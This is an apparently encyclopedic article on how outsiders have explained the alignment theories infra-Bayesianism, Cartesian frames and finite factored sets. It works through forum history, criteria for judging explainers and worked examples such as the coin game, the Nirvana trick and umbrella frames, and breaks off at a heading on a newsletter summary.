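# Outside explainers of infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and similar alignment theories

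## What an outside explainer is and how one can be judged

An explainer is a text, a video or a set of exercises that presents an existing theory to readers who could not easily use the original. Since 2020, people have written explainers for mathematical theories in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Alignment researchers often call such a piece a distillation, and one of them, John Wentworth, called for more "distillers" in April 2022. An explainer is an outside explainer when its main writer is not an originator, meaning a person who created the theory, even if that writer knows the originators well or receives money from them.

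Most of the theories and most of the explainers appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, a companion site with a narrower membership. Three theories have the longest records.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism concerns an agent that must learn about a world too complicated for it to describe fully. A hypothesis in this theory describes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent judges each course of action by the worst result the hypothesis permits.

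Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames model agency by specifying what an agent could do, what its environment could do, and which possible world results from each combination. More than one frame can describe the same world, so one can compare different ways of dividing it into agent and environment.

Garrabrant's finite factored sets describe a finite set of possible worlds through a list of questions, chosen so that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. One can infer which facts come before others in time by working out which questions each fact depends on.

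### Why these theories needed explainers

The purpose of infra-Bayesianism is fairly easy to state. Filan (2021), introducing Kosoy on his podcast AXRP, described it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents that meet something outside the range of possibilities they can consider, or an environment that can simulate what they will do. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, began with the standard picture, in which a learning agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, one of which is true, and pointed out that no agent can even treat every environment as possible. *infra-Bayesianism*, a short entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, describes the theory's central objects as generalising the sets of probability distributions used in an older field, imprecise probability, which themselves generalise single distributions. Someone who had read all three would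 know what the theory is for but could not yet calculate anything with it.

Kosoy and Appel published the calculations on 26 and 27 August 2020, in three posts of exposition and five of proofs. The reading times on LessWrong's topic page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, add up to 235 minutes for the eight posts, which is surely far too little to check the proofs. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) warned readers of "the math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept rests on earlier ones and nobody could take in the whole at a single sitting. They offered a group readthrough on a chat server, partly to find collaborators.

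In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. Several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. Demski thought the theory very promising. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and reviewed his notes more than once, but still did not feel fluent enough to apply the concepts in his own research. The mathematics he listed for applicants was mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. By early 2023, Kosoy had reportedly said that three people fully understood the sequence.

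A commenter under Demski's advertisement noticed a further cause. This reader had searched for lectures on "inframeasure theory", found no videos, and only then realised that the posts were original research, being explained for something like the first time. Students of an older branch of mathematics have textbooks and lecture courses, but here one set of forum posts had to serve as both research paper and textbook. One of the two originators came to a similar view. He wrote in a later comment that he could now explain much of the material better from scratch, and that he had started on a "living textbook" and a set of exercises.

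Garrabrant's factored sets lost readers in much the same way, as far as votes can show. On LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* topic page, his opening post of May 2021 has 157 points, while the six posts where he then developed the theory have between 21 and 36 each.

### Who writes them

Outside writers have one of four relationships with a theory's originators, and the relationship affects how likely the writer is to be right and how much weight a favourable account deserves.

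A stranger works from the published text alone and has nobody to ask, so a stranger's mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Strangers also have little to gain from flattering the theory. When one gets the mathematics right, that is some evidence that a person can learn it from the published text.

A colleague works in the same field and can question the originators directly. Filan, a clear example, interviewed Kosoy and Garrabrant within a few months of each other in 2021 and published two worked examples of his own for factored sets that July. This access helps accuracy, but private conversations leave no public record, so readers have a hard time telling which sentences rest on the writer's own understanding and which repeat what an originator said.

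Students and mentees have even closer access, but they also have a reason to be polite. David Matolcsi spent three and a half months on a fellowship under Kosoy's mentorship and then, in 2023, published both a non-technical explanation of infra-Bayesianism and a long review that was mostly critical of it. Mentees are therefore not always deferential, though readers still have reason to treat a mentee's favorable account with care.

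The originators also hire some writers. The job that Demski advertised required a full understanding of the mathematics, good judgement in exposition and skill as an editor. The work was likely to include independent write-ups explaining the theory afresh from the ground up, and help with a textbook and an exercise sheet. When a commenter later asked whether this had led to a hire and to any output, the answer was "Yes". A hired writer has time and an expert on hand to catch errors, but an employer who praises the result is praising part of the same project. Who pays the writer matters more than whether the writer is paid. Wentworth, who was not an originator, offered a $500 bounty in March 2023 for an account of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and the winner would owe nothing to Kosoy or Appel.

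One commenter doubted that the job needed a single expert. The commenter argued that teaching material is easier to crowdsource than research, and that a wiki would let people improve the existing introductions piece by piece without first mastering the whole theory. This would probably make the introductions clearer, but they might still be wrong, because someone who knows only one part of a theory can polish a passage without noticing that it conflicts with another part.

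Whether someone is an originator or an outsider depends on the theory and the time. Appel is an originator of infra-Bayesianism, but he was writing as an outsider to Garrabrant's theory when he published *Countably Factored Spaces* in September 2021.

### Three tests

An explainer's accuracy can be judged by checking its definitions and theorem statements against the original mathematics and recalculating the numbers in any worked example. This takes some judgment because explainers simplify. In their introduction, Kosoy and Appel argued that sets of probability distributions are not enough, because an agent needs further data attached to each distribution to revise its beliefs properly. An explainer that describes a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions therefore covers a special case. That is fair if the writer says so, but it is an error if the writer then claims results that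 need the missing data.

A theory can also change after an explainer of it is written. Kosoy and Appel now describe the notation of their 2020 posts as obsolete. One of them has written that the theory's device for dealing with environments that predict the agent, at first a "weird hack that happens to work", now follows naturally from the mathematics. It would be unfair to judge a 2021 explainer against the 2025 theory, but a reader in 2025 still needs to know that the theory has changed.

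**Contribution.** A contributor is someone who has published an original result, an extension or a substantive critique of the theory, not just an explanation of it. There is a good case that an explainer led to a contribution if its writer or one of its readers later published original work and said that the explainer brought them to it. Dates alone are weak evidence. Magdalena Wache published an explainer of factored sets in pictures in December 2022, and Matthias G. Mayer published a reformulation of the theory in July 2023. Mayer could have been influenced by Wache's explainer, but could also have learned the theory from Garrabrant's posts or from Garrabrant directly. A writer's own later results are also weak evidence, because someone able to explain a hard theory might well have contributed to it anyway.

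The line between explaining and contributing is not sharp either. Someone who works through a proof to teach it may discover an error that makes it fail, and that discovery is original even if it appears in a tutorial.

An endorsement is a public statement by an originator that an explainer is correct or that people should read it. A correction is a public statement by a named person that a specific claim is wrong. When an explainer's writer thanks an originator for feedback, that counts as neither, because it is only the writer's word and doesn't show what the feedback was or whether the writer followed it.

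A short exchange under Demski's advertisement shows how closely such statements have to be read. A commenter explained that one cannot simply revise every distribution in a set separately, admitted to having forgotten why, and added that the theory had needed a good revision rule to deliver its guarantees. The person who replied, almost certainly Kosoy, an originator of the theory, confirmed the first claim and explained that revising each distribution separately would make plans made in advance disagree with choices made after the revision. But the same person doubted that the rule had been necessary and gave more weight to good learning algorithms. The writer also credited an equivalent rule to a 1993 work by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and said that infra-Bayesianism was new mainly in joining imprecise probability to the theory of reinforcement learning. The identification as Kosoy rests on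 the writer's mention of "our" formalisms and of unpublished results on a class of learning problems about which Kosoy released a paper in 2024.

### Reading the forum record

Comments are the most useful part of the record, because each has an author and a date and usually concerns a particular passage. Edits to a post are harder to use, partly because they can be undated. For example, the introduction to infra-Bayesianism now opens with a note in which Kosoy and Appel advise newcomers to read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The note is a clear endorsement but has no date, though it is presumably no older than May 2025, when Gelb's first introductory post on the theory appeared. Edits can also remove a mistake after somebody has objected to it, so that the objection seems to refer to nothing in the post.

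Points are the balance of readers' votes for and against a post. The two topic pages list the following figures for some originals and some pieces meant to make them easier to understand.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism: original introduction | August 2020 | 111 | 62 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: first technical post | August 2020 | 41 | 20 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: post on decision theory | August 2020 | 22 | 7 |
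| Infra-Bayesianism: Shimi's explainer | January 2021 | 61 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: Demski's job advertisement | March 2022 | 130 | 22 |
| Infra-Bayesianism: beginners' video series | September 2022 | 140 | 6 |
| Factored sets: Garrabrant's opening post | May 2021 | 157 | 97 |
| Factored sets: Wache's explainer in pictures | December 2022 | 189 | 35 |

These scores do not rank the posts by quality. Demski's advertisement contains no mathematics, yet it outscored the introduction to infra-Bayesianism. Its readers were presumably voting for the idea that somebody should explain the theory. Similarly, a vote for a video series may mean that the voter watched it, or only that the voter was glad it existed. Nor does a low score show that a post is wrong. *Against Infrabayesianism*, a one-minute post from July 2025, has a score of minus 15, which reflects how readers received it, not whether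 its argument is sound. Scores also depend on who may vote. Adam Shimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) has 61 points on LessWrong and 27 on the Alignment Forum for the same text.

The zero in the comments column for Shimi's explainer is very weak evidence that the explainer is accurate. Kosoy and Appel may have looked at it and found nothing to correct, but it is just as possible that they corrected it privately before it appeared, or that no competent reader went through it line by line. If only three people could check an account of the whole theory, the lack of public comments from them does not count as approval.

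LessWrong's moderators curate a post by featuring it, usually with a note about why they liked it. Curation is good evidence that a moderator thought the post deserved a wide readership, but the moderators do not claim to have verified its proofs.

The annual review comes later and involves more people. LessWrong's users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. *2020 Review* gives two goals for the process, one of which is to improve the community's long-term cycle of feedback and reward. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, from February 2022, also announced prizes, which a panel would award at the moderators' discretion. The vote also informs a series of printed anthologies, the third of which contains 43 essays by 29 authors, according to *Book Launch*. The review is strong evidence because the delay favours posts that people still value after the first excitement has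 gone.

A favourable review is still evidence of esteem. The introduction to infra-Bayesianism received two written reviews. In one, an originator endorsed his own post. The other reviewer called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency, but added "I say this without actually understanding it" and hoped that brave people would help digest it for everyone else.

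## Infra-Bayesianism as first published in 2020

A Bayesian learner's predictions converge on the truth if one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. The assumption that one of them does is called realizability. Kosoy told Filan that without it, Bayesian reasoning has no guarantees except some results for ergodic environments, which are roughly those that settle into a stable statistical pattern. She thought ergodicity was unrealistic because a physical system settles in that way at thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before then.

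Realizability fails for an agent that lives inside the world it is learning about. The agent has to calculate with every hypothesis it considers, so each hypothesis must be easier to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other, more powerful agents, so it is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses. An agent that could predict its own action exactly would also create a paradox, because it could look at the prediction and do the opposite. In Kosoy's diagnosis, a Bayesian agent is dogmatic because all its hypotheses are easy to compute, so it assigns probability 1 to the false claim that the world is easy to compute.

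Kosoy and Appel noted that theorists already had classical results that didn't assume realizability for learners that only predict. Few such results existed for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect its observations and rewards. They therefore aimed for a more modest guarantee: the agent should do well whenever its environment has some easy-to-compute properties that it can exploit, however complicated the rest may be.

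### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered bits. No single probability distribution expresses this, because a distribution also assigns a probability to every pattern of odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. In one of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin flips, in another they encode the digits of pi, and in others they form a sequence that no computer could generate.

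This is a credal set, meaning a set of distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member). For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Filan asked why the agent couldn't average over the set and then act as an ordinary Bayesian. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. If the agent can compute that average, it is again assuming that the whole sequence is easy to compute.

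An agent with a set of environments and no probabilities over its members needs some other rule for choosing. Kosoy and Appel used maximin. The agent considers each policy, which is a complete plan of what to do after every possible series of observations, and works out its expected utility in every environment in the set. It scores the policy by the lowest of these figures and picks the policy with the highest score. For a policy π and a set of environments B, the score is

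score(π) = minimum over e in B of the expected utility of π in e.

"Murphy" is the theory's name for whatever picks the worst environment, but the theory does not require a real opponent. The agent's score is a lower bound on its expected utility, which is higher if the environment is better for the agent than the worst member of the set. The theory's guarantees are bounds of this sort.

The agent has many such sets in mind, and it gives each of them an ordinary probability. If the set Bᵢ has prior probability ζᵢ, the overall score is

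score(π) = Σᵢ ζᵢ × (minimum over e in Bᵢ of the expected utility of π in e).

The agent therefore uses ordinary Bayesian reasoning about which hypothesis to rely on, and assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. One hypothesis might fix the even bits, another the odd bits, and another the relation between each bit and the next. The hope is that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it.

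That hope depends on the hypotheses being learnable. Suppose an agent earns rewards by predicting coin flips. Under one hypothesis, the coin has an unknown bias that never changes, so the agent can estimate the bias from past flips and will eventually bet well. Under another hypothesis, every flip can have a different bias, and no amount of experience helps. In the comments under the 2020 introduction, one of the originators used these two cases to explain a large open problem: which hypotheses are well enough behaved for an agent to converge on the best policy.

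### The coin example

The agent described so far chooses its whole policy in advance. To learn as it goes, it also needs a rule for revising its hypotheses after an observation. Kosoy and Appel used a small game to show that the obvious rule goes wrong.

A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

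- In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that the coin shows and 0 if it names the other.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says. When the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

There are four possible policies. Each side of the coin has probability 0.5, so a policy's expected utility in an environment is the average of its two payoffs there.

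| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" has the best worst case. A reader of the post asked why the worst case for this policy was not COPY with the coin showing heads, which scores 0. The agent averages over the coin in each environment, then minimises over environments. If it minimised over single outcomes, all four policies would score 0 and the rule could not choose between them.

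Suppose the agent has settled on saying "tails" if the coin lands tails, and then it sees heads. The naive way to update is to condition each environment separately on this observation and apply maximin again. Both environments gave heads a probability of 0.5, so neither becomes more credible. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent. Before the coin landed, it preferred to answer "tails" on heads, because switching to "heads" would have cut its score from 0.5 to 0.25.

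The naive update drops the off-branch value, which is the expected utility the agent had already secured in the case where the coin landed tails. This value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that keeps both this value and the 0.5 probability of its current branch gets a different result.

| Answer on seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
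| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Kosoy and Appel wanted any update rule to have this property, which is called dynamic consistency. It means that if one way of continuing looks better after an observation, the policy containing it should also have looked better from the start.

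The best answer on heads can depend on what the agent would have said on tails. Suppose it had committed to saying "heads" when the coin landed tails. Its off-branch value would then be 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On seeing heads, saying "heads" would give 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" would give 0 and 0.75, with a worst case of 0, so "heads" would now be the better answer. The naive update produces the same tie whichever answer the agent had committed to on tails.

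The reader who had asked about the worst case also proposed a variation that sharpens the conflict, in which saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of nothing. After the naive update, saying "heads" now scores higher, by 0.1 to 0. But in advance, always saying "tails" still scores higher than matching the coin, by 0.5 to 0.3. This reader saw the conflict as a reason to doubt the advance plan.

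One of the originators replied that a critic could say the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing obliges people to keep agreeing with their prior. The originator recommended asking what an earlier self would want if it could bind its later selves, but granted that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust later reasoning over its own. The case for dynamic consistency seems strongest for learning algorithms, because theorists measure an algorithm's performance from the standpoint of its prior. It is weaker as a claim about how people should think.

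### Infradistributions

The coin example uses the probability of the observation and the utility the agent had secured elsewhere, neither of which an ordinary conditional distribution contains. Kosoy and Appel stored both in a pair (m, b), which they called an affine measure, or a-measure. Here m is a measure, which works like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant of zero or more. If f gives the utility of each outcome, the value of the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m. After the coin shows heads, the measures for COPY and REVERSE HEADS both total 0.5, but the constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

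The totals matter when the members of a set disagree about how likely the observation was. Kosoy and Appel gave the example of two distributions that assign an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. An agent that conditions both and then treats them alike ignores a fifty-fold difference in how well they predicted. Keeping totals of 0.5 and 0.01 preserves that difference. But with totals and no constants, every action would look nearly worthless under the distribution that predicted badly, so that distribution would tend to be the worst case and determine the decision.

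An infradistribution, the theory's replacement for a probability distribution, is a closed, convex set of these pairs that also meets some technical conditions. With utilities between 0 and 1, it assigns to f the expected value

E(f) = minimum over (m, b) in the set of m(f) + b.

An infradistribution must also give a guaranteed utility of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed utility of 1 the value 1. After an update, the agent shifts and rescales the values to restore this. In the coin example, earning nothing on heads would have a raw value of 0.25, and earning 1 for certain would have 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 turns the raw values of the two answers, 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", into 0 and 0.5, without changing their order. A credal set is the special case in which every measure has a total of 1 and every constant is 0. The originators later called infradistributions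 of this type "crisp".

Kosoy told Filan that she found it more elegant to forget about sets and think of a probability distribution as a rule that gives the expected value of any function, such as a payoff. For ordinary distributions this rule is linear, so the value of an average of two payoffs is the average of their values. For infradistributions it only has to be monotonic, so that larger payoffs never have lower values, and concave, so that the value of an average of two payoffs is never less than the average of their values.

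The interval from 0.3 to 0.45 shows why. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens has a worst-case value of 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't has a worst-case value of 0.55. The average of the two values is 0.425, but half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain. Concavity therefore expresses a preference for hedging. A theorem called Legendre-Fenchel duality translates between the two descriptions, so an explainer can use either.

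Two further layers make the 2020 posts harder to read. First, Kosoy and Appel allowed measures with negative parts, as long as the constant b is at least as large as the total negative amount, so the expected value never falls below zero. They called each such pair of a measure and a constant an sa-measure, for "signed affine", and used sa-measures to recognise when two different-looking sets are equivalent. Negative measures appear only in intermediate steps, and they told readers to feel free to ignore them in the final results.

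The other layer replaces sets of environments with "belief functions". Suppose a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. No policy could reveal whether the set also contains a third environment, in which action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 to outcome 1, because whichever action the agent plans to take, the third behaves exactly like one of the others. A belief function removes such invisible differences by recording, for each policy, the set of results that policy might produce. In the full theory, the results are sets of sa-measures over histories, which are complete series of actions and observations.

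### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that can simulate the agent offers it two boxes. The agent may take only the first box or take both. The second always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Agents that take only the first box leave with $1,000,000, and agents that take both leave with $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes, still takes both because the contents are already fixed.

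An ordinary reinforcement-learning hypothesis cannot express this problem directly, because its environment responds to the agent's actions, whereas here the contents of the first box depend on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel got round this by writing each possible prediction into a separate environment and giving the agent the whole set, with no probabilities. That isn't enough by itself, because maximin would recommend taking both boxes. The agent's worst case if it takes one box is that the predictor expected two and it gets nothing, while its worst case if it takes both is $1,000.

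The Nirvana trick changes every environment in the set so that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction written into that environment.

| Choice | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward can never be the worst case, so the worst case is always an environment in which the prediction is right, and the agent takes one box. No observation will contradict its strange belief about infinite rewards, because the predictor is assumed not to make mistakes. An agent would also take one box under updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal in which an agent chooses the best overall policy and then sticks to it whatever it learns. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully defined that proposal mathematically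 before infra-Bayesianism.

Counterfactual mugging, another problem Kosoy described to Filan, requires the agent to use both the trick and the off-branch value. A predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. A policy of paying has an expected gain of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing. An agent that updates naively on seeing heads considers only the $100 loss and refuses.

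An infra-Bayesian agent considers one environment in which the predictor expects it to pay and another in which the predictor expects it to refuse. After the agent sees heads, the off-branch value is $500,000 in the first environment and zero in the second. If the agent pays, the second environment yields an infinite reward and drops out, which leaves $499,950. If it refuses, the first environment drops out, which leaves zero, so the agent pays.

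With an infinite reward, the Nirvana trick works only for deterministic policies. An agent that chose its boxes by an internal coin flip would have some chance of defying any prediction, so its expected utility would be infinite in every environment and its policy would seem optimal. Kosoy and Appel therefore used deterministic policies throughout and treated any source of random numbers as part of the environment, where it might be biased, insecure or missing. They also planned a version in which Nirvana gives the ordinary maximum reward of 1 forever. This version fits learning theory better but covers fewer decision problems.

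Kosoy also explained to Filan how the trick, which was ad hoc at first, came to follow from the mathematics. If a hypothesis can contain an empty set of distributions, that set can represent an event the hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an infinite reward means that the event cannot happen.

### Three points to check in a simplified account

An explainer can leave out sa-measures and belief functions and still be accurate, but if it omitted or misstated any of three other points, it would be describing a different theory.

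An accurate account describes an agent that assigns ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses, each of which is a set of possibilities. An agent with a single set containing everything it can't rule out would be much more timid. The discussion under Kosoy and Appel's introduction gives the example of a gambler who is 95 percent sure of facing a normal game with slot machines and gives 5 percent to a hypothesis on which anything might happen, including a fatal meteor strike. Suppose one machine pays 0.7 on average, another pays 0.4, and death counts as 0. The gambler scores the machines at 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and plays the better one. The meteor doesn't affect the decision because it makes every choice equally bad. If the gambler put all the possibilities into one set, both machines would have a worst case of 0.

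A sceptic in the discussion answered that a meteor does not make all choices equal, because people could still spend the time saying tearful goodbyes. One of the originators agreed that an agent with no probabilities at all about the meteor would do that. An agent that gives the meteor a small probability would take only precautions that do little harm in the normal world, such as calling its parents.

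Some readers of the 2020 post confused these two agents. One thought that an infra-Bayesian agent that failed to understand some fundamental particle would treat it as an enemy and might blow up the physics laboratory. Another asked whether the agent would plan for having a stroke in the next few seconds. The replies to both explained that the agent has a prior over hypotheses, one of which can cap the probability of a stroke.

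A writer can still describe the agent's beliefs as one set, made by taking a member from each hypothesis, averaging them using the prior, and collecting every average that can arise this way. This set gives exactly the same scores. It is a mistake to merge the hypotheses without weighting them.

An update must keep the off-branch value. Kosoy told Filan that credal sets alone are enough for an agent that chooses its entire policy in advance and then follows it. An account that uses only credal sets is wrong if it has the agent condition each distribution separately as evidence arrives and still keep to its original plan. Readers can check an account quickly by seeing whether its update rule refers to utility. Off-branch value is an amount of expected utility, so two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence but different goals can end up with different infradistributions, whereas Bayes'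 rule does not depend on goals.

An account of the theory should explain that the agent handles policy-dependent problems by combining worst-case reasoning with the Nirvana trick, which assigns an infinite reward for defying a prediction. That reward would be useless to an agent that assumes the best, which would need an infinite penalty instead. The account should also avoid overstating what the theory solves. Kosoy first told Filan that it "basically solves all the paradoxes", but then added "or at least a very large class of those problems".

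The exception that she and Filan discussed was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the million-dollar box only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent with this policy can still meet a predictor that wrongly expects it to take both boxes and so leaves the million-dollar box empty. Because the agent never sees that box full, it can't disprove the prediction and reach Nirvana, so the wrong prediction remains a possible worst case. The trick does work if the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the box empty, because an agent that takes only the empty box disproves a prediction that it would take both.

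The general requirement, which the originators called pseudocausality, is that nothing may depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Kosoy suggested treating this as a condition for a decision problem to be fair, since a problem can always be designed to defeat one particular agent. But the 2020 introduction promised a way to handle every problem that violates the requirement by using infinite rewards, though with what it called "some mathematical ugliness".

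### How the originators tried to teach it

The sequence began as an attempt at an explainer. Kosoy had written scattered posts about what she then called incomplete models, and Appel wanted to combine them in one short post. Kosoy and Appel recount that this "didn't really work" once they got into the details. Kosoy then found a more general structure with the earlier ideas as special cases, and the project grew for five months. She supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled out the proof sketches and did the writing. He is an early example of an explainer who became one of a theory's originators, though he worked with the inventor of the original ideas.

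The sequence began with eight posts and later grew to 24. LessWrong's contents page lists nine main posts, the last of them a set of exercises, and 15 posts of proofs. Eight of the proof posts belong to a single main post and cover 58 propositions. Kosoy and Appel made the first technical post, *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, required reading for a later miscellany of results.

The authors promised to answer questions during the group readthrough. They told readers with the right mathematical background that they were unusually likely to be able to contribute, because there was so much "shovel-ready work" to do. The invitation suited people who were nearly ready to do research better than those who only wanted to understand the theory.

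The originators also became less satisfied with parts of the original posts. One of them commented after the 2021 interview that the post on decision theory had not held up nearly as well as *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. The planned "living textbook" was meant to change as the theory did. When a reader building a curriculum asked whether a public version existed, its author recommended his exercises as the most useful reference. He also advised linking to the 2020 introduction because it served as a table of contents for the other posts.

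## Cartesian frames and their summaries, 2020 to 2021

Scott Garrabrant published twelve posts on Cartesian frames between 22 October and 11 November 2020, starting eight weeks after infra-Bayesianism appeared. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he treated the line between an agent and its environment as a choice of description, whereas most models of agency treat it as a fact about the world.

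A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts, written (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of options open to the environment, and · is a function that takes an option a from A and an option e from E and gives the resulting world, a · e. A frame contains no probabilities or goals, so it doesn't specify what the agent will do or ought to do.

### Control and observation in a small frame

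*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides for a talk that October, gives the example of an agent that either carries an umbrella or doesn't, in either rainy or sunny weather. One can write the frame as a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

Here ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, ns is the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on. A property of the world is a set of worlds, so "the agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. For any set S:

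- the agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S;
- the agent can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S;
- the agent can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

This agent can ensure {ur, us} by taking the umbrella and prevent it by leaving the umbrella at home, so it controls that set. By the same reasoning, it controls {nr, ns} and no other set. It can ensure a larger set such as {ur, us, nr}, but it can't prevent that set because every row contains at least one of the three worlds. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

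In this theory, an agent can observe something if it can make its choice depend on it. More precisely, the agent can observe S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that gives the same result as a₀ wherever that result is in S and the same result as a₁ wherever it is outside S. The agent above can't observe rain, because the matrix has no row for "umbrella if it rains, none if it's sunny", which would read ur, ns.

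An agent that sees the weather before choosing has two more options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it's sunny | nr | us |

This agent can observe rain, because combining the rainy outcomes of one row with the dry outcomes of another always gives a row in the frame. It still can't observe whether it has an umbrella, for a reason that applies to every frame. To do so, it would need an option that amounts to "have no umbrella if I have one, and have one if I don't". On a rainy day, that option couldn't lead to ur, where the agent has an umbrella, because the rule would then require nr, and it couldn't lead to nr because the rule would then require ur.

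The same contradiction arises whenever a column contains worlds both inside and outside S, so if the agent can observe S, every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside it. But if the agent controls S, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it, and every column crosses both rows. So no agent can observe a set that it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. Meeting the column condition isn't enough to make a set observable. In the first matrix, each column contains only rain or only sun, yet the agent can't act on the difference.

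These definitions give some strange results. A powerless bystander with only one option can "observe" everything, because every conditional plan it could form is the option it already has. An agent that chose the weather as well as the umbrella would have a frame with four rows and one column. It could observe only the empty set and W, but it would control every set that contains some but not all of the four worlds. A reader pointed out that Garrabrant had mistakenly listed only the empty set and single worlds as preventable for this agent, which can prevent any set that leaves out at least one world.

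### What Chu spaces add

A morphism is a way of relating two frames over the same worlds. Suppose C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent, and h maps each environment of D to an environment of C. For any option of C's agent and any environment of D, the equation requires the resulting world to be the same whether g maps the option into D or h maps the environment into C. Garrabrant described a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of C interact with the environment of D.

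There is a morphism from the first umbrella frame to the second, which sends "umbrella" to "umbrella", "no umbrella" to "no umbrella" and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the smaller frame has no row that "umbrella only if it rains" could be sent to. Garrabrant therefore read a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. In particular, D's agent can guarantee anything that C's agent can. If row a of C lies inside S, then so does row g(a) of D, because every entry in row g(a) also appears in row a.

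Mathematicians already knew these structures as Chu spaces. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant credited mathematicians with the mathematical object but not with his interpretation of it. The connection gave him existing operations for combining frames. In the sum of two frames, the agent chooses which frame's options to use. In the product, the environment chooses which frame applies, so the agent has to prepare an option for each.

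The umbrella example shows why this is useful. In one frame it always rains, in another it is always sunny, and in both the agent can choose "umbrella" or "no umbrella". The product of these frames is the four-row matrix of the agent that sees the weather. Being able to observe rain is therefore the same as having a separate, free choice for each kind of weather, and Garrabrant could derive this ability from an operation that mathematicians had defined for other purposes.

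### Shah's newsletter summary

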